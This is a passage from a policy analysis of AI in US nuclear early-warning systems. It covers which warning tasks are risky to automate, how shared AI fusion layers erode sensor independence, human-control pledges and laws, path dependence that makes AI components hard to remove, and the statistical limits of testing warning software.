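The table ranks seven tasks by the harm a mistake could do, starting with the least. The ranking and the times are rough judgements, and the times for the last four tasks rely on Blair's schedule.

| Task | Time for a human check | Taking the task back |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Days or weeks | Easy: technicians return to fixed service intervals |
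| Network security | Minutes to hours for an alert; none if the software cuts links itself | Easy if analysts keep their own tools |
| Detecting sensor faults | Hours on a normal day, minutes during an alert | Easy if built-in tests and voice contact with the site remain |
| Filtering tracks | Up to three minutes | Easy if the software only labels tracks, hard if it hides them |
| Fusing sensors | Up to three minutes before the first report | Hard unless separate feeds and displays remain |
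| Assessing the threat | The same three minutes | Hard once analysts stop making their own assessments |
| Briefing options | Part of the president's seven minutes | Easy to switch off, harder to stop relying on |

Lin considers predictive maintenance a good place to gain experience with AI. The AI predicts when parts will fail so that technicians can replace them just beforehand. Airlines and factories do similar work. When a prediction is wrong, technicians usually replace a good part or miss a bad one, and they soon find out which predictions were right.

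Network security also has many commercial equivalents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists better security and resilience among the most likely uses of AI in nuclear command systems. The danger depends on what the software is allowed to do by itself. If it only alerts an analyst, a mistake may waste some time or let an intruder through. But if it can disconnect a radar site whose data look strange, it is part of the warning chain, and it could disconnect the site during an attack, when data may look strangest.

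Software that monitors sensors for faults could help crews dismiss a false alarm quickly. NTI suggests that AI could check the health of the system continuously during a crisis. Such a tool might have helped with the faulty chip of June 1980. But it could also label a healthy sensor as faulty during a real attack, or report that a broken one is working. Crews can limit this risk if the software shows the basis for each assessment and leaves the sensor's data on the screen.

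Track filtering is the first task in the table where one mistake could hide an attack. It would reduce crews' work, but the main fear is that the software will reject a launch unlike any in its training data. If the software only labels doubtful tracks, a commander can tell crews to ignore the labels and return to the old procedure the same day. If it instead hides those tracks, removing 80 percent of the total, and the Space Force reduces its crews to match, switching it off will give the smaller crews five times as many tracks to check. Returning the task to people would then require hiring and training as well as a software change.

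### How fusion can weaken confirmation

Fusing data from several sensors could reveal a missile too faint for any single sensor to identify confidently, and could produce steadier tracks. But shared processing can also weaken dual phenomenology. A worked example illustrates by how much, though all its numbers are assumptions and may differ greatly from those of real warning systems.

Suppose one event in a million is an attack, and a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other events. In a million events, it will flag on average 0.99 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events. Although the sensor is accurate, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real because attacks are so rare.

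If we add a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors have unrelated causes, about 98 percent of attacks will trigger both sensors (0.99 × 0.99), but only one in a million harmless events will (0.001 × 0.001). A million events therefore produce about 0.98 real double alarms and one false one, so a double alarm is real about 49 percent of the time.

Finally, suppose that one AI layer processes the data from both sensors. When it mistakes a harmless event for an attack in one sensor's data, it makes the same mistake with the other sensor's data 10 percent of the time. The chance of a false double alarm rises to about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Only about 1 percent of double alarms are now real.

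In general, the chance that a double alarm is real is

*pd*² / [*pd*² + (1 − *p*)*fc*]

where *p* is the base rate of attacks, *d* is the share of attacks each sensor catches and *f* is the share of harmless events each one flags. The last term, *c*, is the chance that the second sensor flags a harmless event when the first already has. For independent sensors *c* equals *f*, which is 0.001 here. The shared layer raises it to about 0.1.

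The shared layer might also make each sensor more accurate, which is usually the reason for installing it. The last two rows of the table assume that it cuts each sensor's false alarms by 80 percent, as in the false-track study, without causing the sensors to miss more real attacks.

| Arrangement | Real alarms per million events | False alarms per million events | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
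| One sensor | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| Two sensors, shared AI layer | 0.98 | 101 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors, each with its own filter | 0.98 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Two sensors, shared AI layer that also filters | 0.98 | 20 | 5% |

Separate filters make a double alarm far more trustworthy, which supports the case for AI. But if both sensors share a layer with the same filtering, a double alarm is much less trustworthy than one from two unfiltered sensors, even though each sensor has fewer false alarms. The shared layer would have to cut each sensor's false alarms a hundredfold to get back to 49 percent. Fusion can therefore remove the independence that makes confirmation useful, and testing only the accuracy of each sensor would not reveal the loss.

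The example is simplified. Real sensors are not fully independent even without AI, since a satellite launch can look suspicious on both infrared and radar. People also check the alarms, and an attack is more likely in a crisis. If one event in 10,000 were an attack, a double alarm would be real 99 percent of the time with independent sensors and 49 percent with the shared layer. Independence would still matter a great deal, and AI summaries might be the reason a leader believed an attack had become more likely.

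The same arithmetic shows how a confidence score can create the false confidence that Shanahan describes. If engineers test the single sensor on events, half of which are attacks, 99.9 percent of its alarms will be real. In service, where one event in a million is an attack, only 0.1 percent will be. If the display shows the test figure next to an alarm, a commander could be almost certain that a false alarm is a real attack.

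Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and making sure decision-makers can check AI conclusions against independent sources. Different training data should reduce shared errors, though perhaps not by much if developers all rely on similar simulated attacks. A stronger safeguard would be to keep a separate alarm for each sensor and use the fused picture only as an extra display. Crews could then remove the fused picture and still have two sensors to compare. The Space Force will have to decide whether to keep separate alarms when it adds radar data to FORGE.

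In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that an attack would produce. The result of this thought experiment depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI connected directly to the radars and satellites might have identified the alarm as false because they were detecting nothing, but one that received only the computer's output could not have done so.

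### Assessment and briefing

Threat assessment involves judging what the detections mean, including whether another state intends to attack. AI could search far more intelligence and diplomatic reporting than an officer can read in three minutes. But Lin considers judgements of intent inherently risky for AI because there is no clear truth to check them against. Analysts may never learn what a foreign leader was planning, whereas they can eventually check a radar track against where the object went.

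Messmer describes the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Both of his reasons came from outside the sensor data. Engineers could give an AI such information, but they would have to know beforehand that it would matter. Messmer adds that there are few data from real nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises could misread one.

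Mistakes in briefing the president on options could do the most harm because there is no later check before the decision. Vaddi suggests that AI could track which targets have been destroyed and recommend which of the others matter most for the president's aims. People would struggle to do this during a nuclear war. But the software might omit a good option, such as waiting, or present a doubtful one too favourably. Lin would accept AI more readily for choosing targets in advance, when planners have time to review its suggestions, than during an attack.

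Briefing the president is the most consequential task, but sensor fusion may be harder to take back from AI. If the briefing software failed, a president could return to the prepared options. Removing fusion software would require sensor feeds and skills that people may have let lapse. An authority that ranked proposals only by how close they come to the launch decision might therefore reject a briefing tool that staff could easily do without and approve a fusion layer that would be hard to remove.

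### What human-control pledges cover

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these pledges cover the decision to use the weapons but leave open how much AI may do in early warning and assessment.

McGuire traces the American pledge to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which in 2021 recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He says people sometimes misremember the recommendation as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". McGuire suggested a US pledge while working at the White House that year. He recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI make such a decision.

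The resulting human-in-the-loop rule in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further than the commission did, because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as to executing them. France, Britain and the United States used similar wording that year in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The State Department included the same principle in a draft declaration on military AI but removed every reference to nuclear weapons from the final version.

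The word "informing" could cover early warning, but Lin thinks it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data. He imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to the national leader. He thinks this would technically satisfy the pledges, since a human would still decide. That reading fits Britain's promise of "human political control" better than the American wording, which also calls for a human in the loop when the leader is being informed. But the American wording covers only "critical" actions, and officials could decide that filtering tracks is not critical.

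The US-Chinese statement of 16 November 2024 is narrower. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but the statement places no limit on AI in either country's warning system. Vaddi, whose government had worked on this for about two years, would not call it an agreement and described it as only the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step. India took a similarly narrow position in October 2026, when its delegate told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

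American law leaves a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* lists the three safeguards named in the section: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. All three concern the weapons or the orders sent to them, rather than the warnings that reach the president. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that this was deliberate. It says the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

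Since then, Congress and the president have mostly encouraged military AI. The Senate's draft of the 2026 defence act would have sped up an AI fusion platform for early warning among missile-defence systems, but Congress dropped this from the final act, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill emphasises human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

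In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The demand covers whole systems, not only the decision to launch, but the resolution does not mention early warning or define oversight.

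The General Assembly adopted the resolution, which is not legally binding, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

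Speaking also for Britain and the United States, France objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three governments repeated their own pledge, including the word "informing". Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore school of international studies. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems. According to a United Nations transcript, Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the resolution's ambition.

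NPT members did not settle the matter in 2026 either. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that their review conference ended in May without consensus. On 4 December, a conference of the 75 parties to a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, called for human control and warned specifically about AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the December conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

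## Connecting the component: how other systems come to depend on it

After an authority gives a task to AI, engineers connect the AI component to the rest of the warning chain, and other programs, displays and offices start using its output. Pledges of human control do not cover this stage. Each connection may be sensible by itself, but it makes the component harder to remove. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make it harder to switch to alternatives later.

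### How early choices persist

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY layout to the early 1870s, after its inventor had spent years rearranging the keys to stop the typebars from clashing. Better machines had removed that problem by the 1890s, yet manufacturers were all moving to QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which began on QWERTY machines and spread from the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

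A warning component could follow the same pattern. The software may be easy to replace, while the procedures, alert settings and habits that have grown up around it are hard to change. Neighbouring systems make change harder still, as they did for railways. According to EH.Net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, companies building new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Once they had built a line, they rarely wanted to convert it unless the neighbouring lines converted too.

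The economist Brian Arthur turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose components A and B do the same job, and A is worth 10 to a new user while B is worth 12. Each earlier user of a component adds 1 to its value, because more users mean more corrected faults, more compatible displays and more trained staff. If A is ready a year before B and three offices connect to it in that time, A is worth 13 to the fourth office and B is still worth 12, so the fourth office also picks A. If the first three had waited for B, B would have been worth 15 to the fourth. All four offices end up with the poorer component, even though each made a reasonable choice.

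In general, a user who prefers B by a margin *m* will still choose A if A leads by more than *m*/*r* users, where *r* is the value each earlier user adds. Here *m* is 2 and *r* is 1, so a lead of three is enough. In an earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur imagined two groups of users with opposite preferences who arrive in random order. The lead goes up and down until one technology is so far ahead that even users who prefer its rival choose it. From then on everyone chooses it, so which technology wins depends on who happened to come first.

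In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) applied this reasoning to governments. He defines path dependence narrowly, to mean that switching to a previously plausible alternative gets harder over time. He takes four causes from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and the expectation that a popular option will last. All four could apply to a warning component. Installing and approving it is expensive, crews learn its quirks, other programs adopt its data format, and officers who expect it to stay will build on it.

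### Would foresight or competition correct the mistake?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) argues that people usually avoid or correct lock-in to a worse option. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices persist, but say this is often harmless, and that many choices look wrong only because of facts nobody knew at the time. In their view, a market has failed only if someone could feasibly have done better with the knowledge available. They think this is rare, because anyone who sees a better option can make money by getting people to use it.

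In the small case, the supplier of B could offer the fourth office a discount of slightly more than 1. If that office accepted, A and B would each be worth 13 to the fifth office, so a token discount would be enough to win it, and B would win from the sixth office onwards without a discount. If ten offices were already using A, the discounts would have to start at just over 8 and would total about 36 before B could win without them. A supplier with foresight can therefore correct the mistake, but the correction becomes much more expensive the longer the supplier waits.

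Liebowitz and Margolis use home video recorders to support their argument. Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start in the United States, but VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of their launch there. They also consider David's keyboard history highly doubtful. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence has subtler implications for policy than his critics assume. He had already acknowledged in his 1985 article that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

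In nuclear warning, the objection depends first on whether anyone would learn that a component was inferior. People buying video recorders could easily compare recording times. Crews processing infrared data also get regular feedback, because they see real launches on most shifts. Officers further along the chain, who judge whether a launch is part of an attack on North America, get much less feedback because no such attack has ever happened. Pierson describes a similar problem in politics, where performance is hard to observe and it is even harder to tell which part of a complex system caused a failure.

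Competition is also weaker because a company without the right clearances cannot find out how the existing component is connected, so it would struggle to show that its own product was a safe replacement. Buying software has become faster, at least for general military use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the time needed to choose a supplier had fallen from months to less than ten days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Faster buying helps a rival win a new contract, but it does not make it easier to disconnect a product that other systems already use.

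NC3 formally has one buyer, but in practice many organisations share that role. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that too many NC3 responsibilities remain divided among organisations, even though the head of Strategic Command formally leads the whole enterprise. This division weakens the advantage a single buyer should have in correcting mistakes. David blamed the keyboard's persistence on scattered decisions by many firms and typists, whereas a defence secretary can order every office to change systems on the same day.

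Liebowitz and Margolis limit their argument to markets. In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Path Dependence* (1998), they write that where a state or military controls the proceeds of production, people may have no feasible way to pay for an improvement, so poor solutions may last. They had despots in mind, but their reasoning partly applies to Pentagon purchasing, because an officer who finds a better component cannot buy it and keep the savings.

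Military buyers can also entrench a technology in civilian use. Cowan (1990) argues that light-water reactors came to dominate civilian nuclear power largely because the US Navy had adopted and developed them early for submarines. Cowan notes that the design was considered inferior to its rivals. Pierson notes that critics dispute many of the examples in this literature because they doubt that the losing technology was better.

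The objection is therefore weaker for nuclear warning than for consumer goods, but the theory cannot predict how hard any particular component would be to remove. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, installing a component that later proves unsafe was not an avoidable error if nobody could have known it was unsafe. But an authority can know from the start that each new connection will make a component harder to remove, and it can limit that difficulty without knowing which component will fail.

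### Thresholds, hidden users and entangled models

In a warning system, other programs could come to depend on the exact scores a classifier produces. Suppose a classifier scores each track from 0 to 1, and another program alerts an officer to any track that scores above 0.8. Engineers chose 0.8 because only 1 percent of false tracks score higher. They then install a more accurate classifier that gives higher scores overall, so 3 percent of false tracks exceed 0.8. With the 6,500 potential missile events a month that Sodders reported, almost all of them false, the officer would get about 195 false alerts a month instead of 65 until someone raised the threshold. Every other program that uses the scores may need a similar change, followed by new tests.

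Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this kind of problem in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that machine learning adds its own forms of "technical debt", a software engineering term for later maintenance costs that result from quick early progress. They summed up one cause as "changing anything changes everything". A learned model combines all its inputs, so engineers cannot change one without changing the effect of the others. For example, if they retrained a missile classifier after recalibrating a satellite's brightness readings, the model might also give altitude a different weight, and tracks with normal brightness could then get new scores.

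Sculley and colleagues also warned about training a second model to correct the first one's errors. The second model learns the first one's mistakes, so improving the first can make the combined result worse. A warning centre that added a correction layer to a supplier's classifier, perhaps because it could not alter the classifier itself, would then have to remove or retrain both models together.

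Another source of debt is what Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers, which use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives a commercial example in which developers change how a model splits text into pieces. A program that uses the model then starts to misjudge whether customers' comments are positive or negative, and business reports change without anyone noticing a fault.

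American missile warnings go to many recipients. SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, lists the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Canadian government, a British space operations centre, designated combatant commanders and "other users". Some overseas commands also receive satellite data directly and process it locally. Before removing a component, an authority would have to find out how each recipient uses the component's output, including in any programs the recipient has built itself.

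The way software handles duplicate messages can create a dependency. According to the instruction, sensor reports travel to the correlation centre by a fast everyday route and a slower one built to survive an attack. Once the fast copy has arrived, software discards the slow one. If engineers installed a component on the fast route only, and it altered details that this software uses to match the copies, the centre might count one launch as two. This fault is hypothetical, but it would be easy to miss in a test of the component alone.

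Later research suggests that newer kinds of AI have the same problems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) considers the 2015 patterns still relevant to language models, although the original list does not cover much of the software that now surrounds them. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that reuse other people's trained models, found that small changes in one model's output can break later stages without a visible error.

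Problems can spread further when several AI agents (models that carry out tasks in sequence) work on the same job. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an insurance company that passed cases through separate agents for car, home and life policies. A change to one step could require staff to revalidate the whole chain. A supplier's update could also change an agent's behaviour even if the company had changed nothing. According to *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), undeclared consumers also appear among agents, when one agent uses another's output without a documented interface.

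All of this evidence comes from commercial or open-source software, which usually has looser controls than a missile-warning system, so nuclear warning may have far fewer hidden users. Users of language models, however, may leave no technical trace. If an officer regularly copies a model's summary into a morning briefing, the briefing depends on the model, but a search of the software connections would not find that dependence.

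### Losing the fallback

Dependence grows faster when a new system replaces old ones. Stanley said that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that military personnel used to analyse data. He did not name them, and nothing suggests that they were part of missile warning. Retiring old software makes sense because every extra system needs money, staff and security updates. But a command that removed Maven after shutting down its predecessors would have to restore them, buy a replacement or do the work by hand.

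Defense One reports that the Pentagon is also extending Maven to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. Stanley wants a "golden thread" of data running from sensors through analysis to decisions and action. The more jobs Maven is used for, the more staff will object to switching it off, including people with no view on whether it is safe for nuclear assessment.

The contract can also make the military dependent on a supplier. Stanley said the Pentagon used to be "standoffish" about renting software as a service but is now willing to pay for a licence and leave development to the company. It also plans to customise commercial AI models with its own data. This gives the military quicker updates and saves it much of the development cost. But if the supplier owns the code, the military may be unable to repair it or hand it to a competitor. Even data the military owns may be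 hard to move if they are stored in the supplier's format.

These are examples of supplier dependence, which means that one company's product is hard to replace with another's. Automation dependence means that the task is hard to do without automation from any supplier. A warning centre that could swap two companies' classifiers within an hour would have almost no supplier dependence. But its automation dependence would be severe if its crews could no longer cope with the unfiltered tracks, because the centre had cut staff or the crews had lost the skill. Swapping classifiers would not help if both failed on the same unfamiliar kind of missile.

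Open data formats, rights to the code and a second supplier reduce supplier dependence, but only a working manual procedure or older system reduces automation dependence. Being able to switch suppliers easily might even weaken that fallback by making it look unnecessary. The 2026 removal of Claude from US classified systems concerned one company's product, so it is mainly evidence about supplier dependence.

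### How long recertification could take

Officials may have to recertify a changed system, or formally approve it again, before it can return to service. Removing a component can therefore mean recertifying every system that uses it. To see how quickly this work could grow, suppose three systems depend on a component when it enters service, the number doubles every two years, and each system takes two months to recertify.

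| Years in service | Dependent systems | Recertified by one team | Recertified by four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 1 year | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 | 2 years | 6 months |
| 6 | 24 | 4 years | 1 year |

With one team recertifying the dependent systems, an authority that decided to remove the component at the start would need six months. If it waited six years, it would need four years, unless it accepted the risk of running systems it had not recertified. If the doubling continued, another 24 dependent systems would appear in the next two years, while the team could recertify only 12. The team would never catch up unless the authority first banned new connections.

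The doubling is the most doubtful assumption. If the component gained three dependent systems every two years instead, there would be 12 after six years, and one team would need two years. The real number might also level off once every likely user had connected. On the other hand, the four-team column assumes the teams can work separately. If a change to one system required new tests of the others, as in the insurance company's chain of agents, extra teams would save less time.

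The Pentagon does not appear to publish recertification times for individual warning systems. Stanley called getting permission to test and operate software on military networks one of the "clear bottlenecks" in adopting it, and said that the full process, from inviting proposals to granting permission to operate, could take 18 months. The 18 months include choosing a supplier, so they are not directly comparable with the two months assumed here. His office is trying out AI to speed up approvals. Faster approval would shorten a removal but also let new systems that depend on the component enter use sooner.

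US policy makes some growth in these connections likely. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Hays accepts that nuclear modernisation must fit in with this effort, but insists that the safety and control of nuclear weapons must still come first.

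### Budgets, careers and rivals

People and organisations also come to depend on a component. Pierson argues that once a policy exists, people invest in skills and relationships that suit it, which makes the policy harder to abandon. He adds that politicians tend to think in the short term and that many political institutions have rules that favour the status quo. He was writing about public policy, but a military programme has similar features. As a programme of record, Maven will probably have staff whose jobs depend on it and contractors who lobby to keep it.

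That status also affects what other people expect. An engineer choosing a data source for a new display will prefer one that will still exist in ten years. Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely, so a formal promise of permanence could lead people to build systems that depend on the component before it has been proven. Agile Defense's specialists could add many small dependencies as they help NORAD's operators build AI workflows. Those workflows may be useful, but someone will have to find and replace them if the model behind them is removed.

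The incentives for individual officers are harder to document. An officer who introduces a successful tool can show an immediate benefit, while one who maintains an unused fallback may have nothing to show for years. If a removal goes wrong, the person who ordered it is easy to identify. This probably discourages removals, although no study of warning officers' careers appears to have tested it.

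A government may also keep a doubtful component because it fears falling behind a rival. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with the early nuclear arms race, in which each side's attempts to regain an advantage made deterrence less stable. They note that AI advances much faster than nuclear weapons did, so the technology may change before negotiators finish an agreement. A president who considered removing AI from early warning would want to know whether China relied on something similar, but public evidence about Chinese systems is mostly inference. This uncertainty makes it easy to argue for keeping the component. Stanley made a general version of the argument when he said that doing things the way the military has always done them is the "most risky" option.

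That argument is sometimes right, since an old system can miss threats that a new one would catch. But it concerns how useful the component is, not how hard it is to remove. Even an authority convinced that AI improves early warning would gain from keeping components easy to remove, because it could then replace a mediocre one with a better one.

### Secrecy and control boards

Classification makes dependencies harder to trace. The government divides some secret information into compartments, and even people with a high clearance need specific permission to see what is in each one. Suppose the 24 dependent systems in the earlier example are split among four compartments, six in each. Any two systems might be linked, so there are 276 possible links. A team cleared for one compartment could check only 15 of them, and a team cleared for two could check 66. Most of the possible links will not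 exist, but neither team can rule out those it is not allowed to examine.

A few senior officials may have access to every compartment, but they are unlikely to have the time or technical knowledge to trace software connections. Secrecy also limits who can do the repairs. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command needed data scientists with AI expertise "across multiple classifications", according to Hays. If there are too few such people, an authority that planned for four recertification teams may be able to staff only one. Secrecy restricts inspectors from outside the military even more.

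Secrecy has the advantage of keeping casual users out. A programmer at an ordinary company may be able to connect to a colleague's model without asking, but one working on a classified system may need a clearance, an approved network connection and a reason for access, each of which can leave a record. Dividing classified work into compartments may therefore reduce the number of hidden dependencies, but it may also make the remaining ones harder to find.

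Strict control over changes can help in the same way. Under SI 534-16, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office must maintain "strict control" of the system's architecture and procedures through its review and control boards. Hayes interprets this as centralised control meant to stop uncoordinated changes from undermining the mission. A board that meets before each new connection can ask who will use the output, whether those users can manage without it, and who will tell them if it changes. These reviews delay useful additions, but they also slow the doubling assumed in the four-year example.

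The instruction also makes the office responsible for advocating new warning capabilities, which may conflict with its first duty. The boards will have difficulty with software like FORGE, which changes continuously. They must either review many minor changes or approve some kinds in advance. Advance approval makes "changing anything changes everything" a practical problem, because a change that looks minor to the supplier may shift the scores on which another system's threshold depends.

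The boards may have no authority over a general platform such as Maven. A board that reviews additions carefully will probably review removals just as carefully, so strict control can keep the number of dependent systems low but make each one slower to disconnect. The instruction's emergency rule avoids that delay when a fault is obvious, because it lets a unit disable its own reporting channel if the channel keeps producing false data. The rule would be less useful against a component that is wrong only occasionally and whose users have already adjusted their thresholds to allow for its errors.

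## Testing a system that has never seen a real attack

A component that makes only occasional mistakes may run for years before anyone has reason to switch it off. Testers try to find those mistakes sooner, and a failed test may be the best argument an official has for removing a component that its users like. Nuclear warning is unusually hard to test because no country's warning system has ever faced a nuclear attack. Engineers can measure how a component handles ordinary days, past launches and simulated attacks, but they must infer how it would handle a real attack.

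### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded sensor data | How the component would have handled past launches and false tracks | New missiles and new deception |
| Simulated attack | Behaviour in a large attack that no sensor has recorded | Whether a real attack would look like the simulation |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to fool the component) | That a particular weakness exists | Whether there are others |
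| Silent running on live data, with the output hidden from crews | False alarms under current conditions, and disagreements with the old system | Response to an attack, and how crews would use the output |
| Exercise with real crews | Whether people notice the component's mistakes | How they would act if they believed the attack was real |

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends some of these methods. It calls for measuring errors on data from the setting where the component will be used, even if those data are highly classified. It also recommends trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and red-teaming of both the operators and the software, but it does not specify what results would count as passing.

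Simulation is the only way to test how a component responds to hundreds of missiles aimed at North America. But if the same simulator also produced the training data, the test is partly circular. The model may have learned to recognise a quirk of the simulator, such as exhaust plumes that are slightly too smooth, in which case it would pass for the wrong reason. Realistic simulated data are also dangerous near a live system, as the training tape incident of November 1979 showed.

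Silent running affects removal most directly. While it lasts, crews still rely on the old system, so the authority can easily abandon the new component. After the new component enters service, engineers can run the old system silently instead. This costs money, but it keeps the older software in working order and produces a list of cases in which the two systems disagree, though someone then has to find out which was right.

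### What a clean record can prove

If a component has run for *T* years without a false alarm, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 3/*T* a year. The rule assumes that false alarms occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, so the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*T*, there would have been a better than 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm by now.

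| Time without a false alarm | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 a year |
| 6 months | 6 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 15 years | 1 in 5 years |
| 300 years | 1 in 100 years |

A component that has run for three months without a false alarm may never produce one, but those months alone cannot rule out a rate of 12 a year. Supporting a claim of fewer than one false alarm in 100 years would take 300 years of operation without one. A single false alarm in that time would raise the requirement to about 470 years.

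Frequent updates make this worse. If a supplier replaces the model every quarter, no version is in live service for more than three months, so the limit based on its own record never drops below 12 a year. SciTec promised four major deliveries of FORGE in 24 months. If each delivery changed a model that affects warnings, each version would have about six months of service, which gives a limit of 6 a year.

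A supplier could argue that the old version's record should still count because the new version is nearly the same. Engineers can check how similar the two are by running both on the same data. If they gave the same answer on each of 100,000 tracks, the rule of three would put the share of answers that differ below 3 in 100,000. Sodders reported about 78,000 potential missile events a year, so up to two or three answers a year could still change. Such close agreement would justify carrying over much of the old record, but only for data like those in the comparison.

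The rule also assumes a constant rate of false alarms. But they may cluster, because a failing part or an unusual angle of the sun can cause several in a row. Conditions also change in a crisis, when more aircraft are flying, more forces are moving, and a rival may be jamming sensors. Ten years without a false alarm might include only a few days like that.

### Why missed attacks are harder to test

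The same rule applies to missed launches if we count launches instead of years. If a component detects all of *n* launches, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share it misses is about 3/*n*. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 percent takes 300 launches without a miss.

Crews get far more evidence about the software's false alarms than about its misses. On Sodders's figures, three months would bring about 19,500 events, but only about 16 would be real launches that the software could miss. Even if it caught all 16, it could still be missing up to 19 percent of launches (17 percent by the exact formula). If the 100,000 tracks in the false-track study had the same mix as the crews' normal workload, about 83 were real launches. Discarding none of them would still be consistent with missing one launch in 28.

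Hayes's higher count of six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift would give a much larger sample. With three shifts a day, even six per shift is about 1,600 missiles a quarter, enough to bring the limit down to about 0.2 percent. Within months, there might therefore be good evidence of how well the software handles common types of missile. But most of these missiles would be familiar types, launched a few at a time by states that were not trying to blind the satellites.

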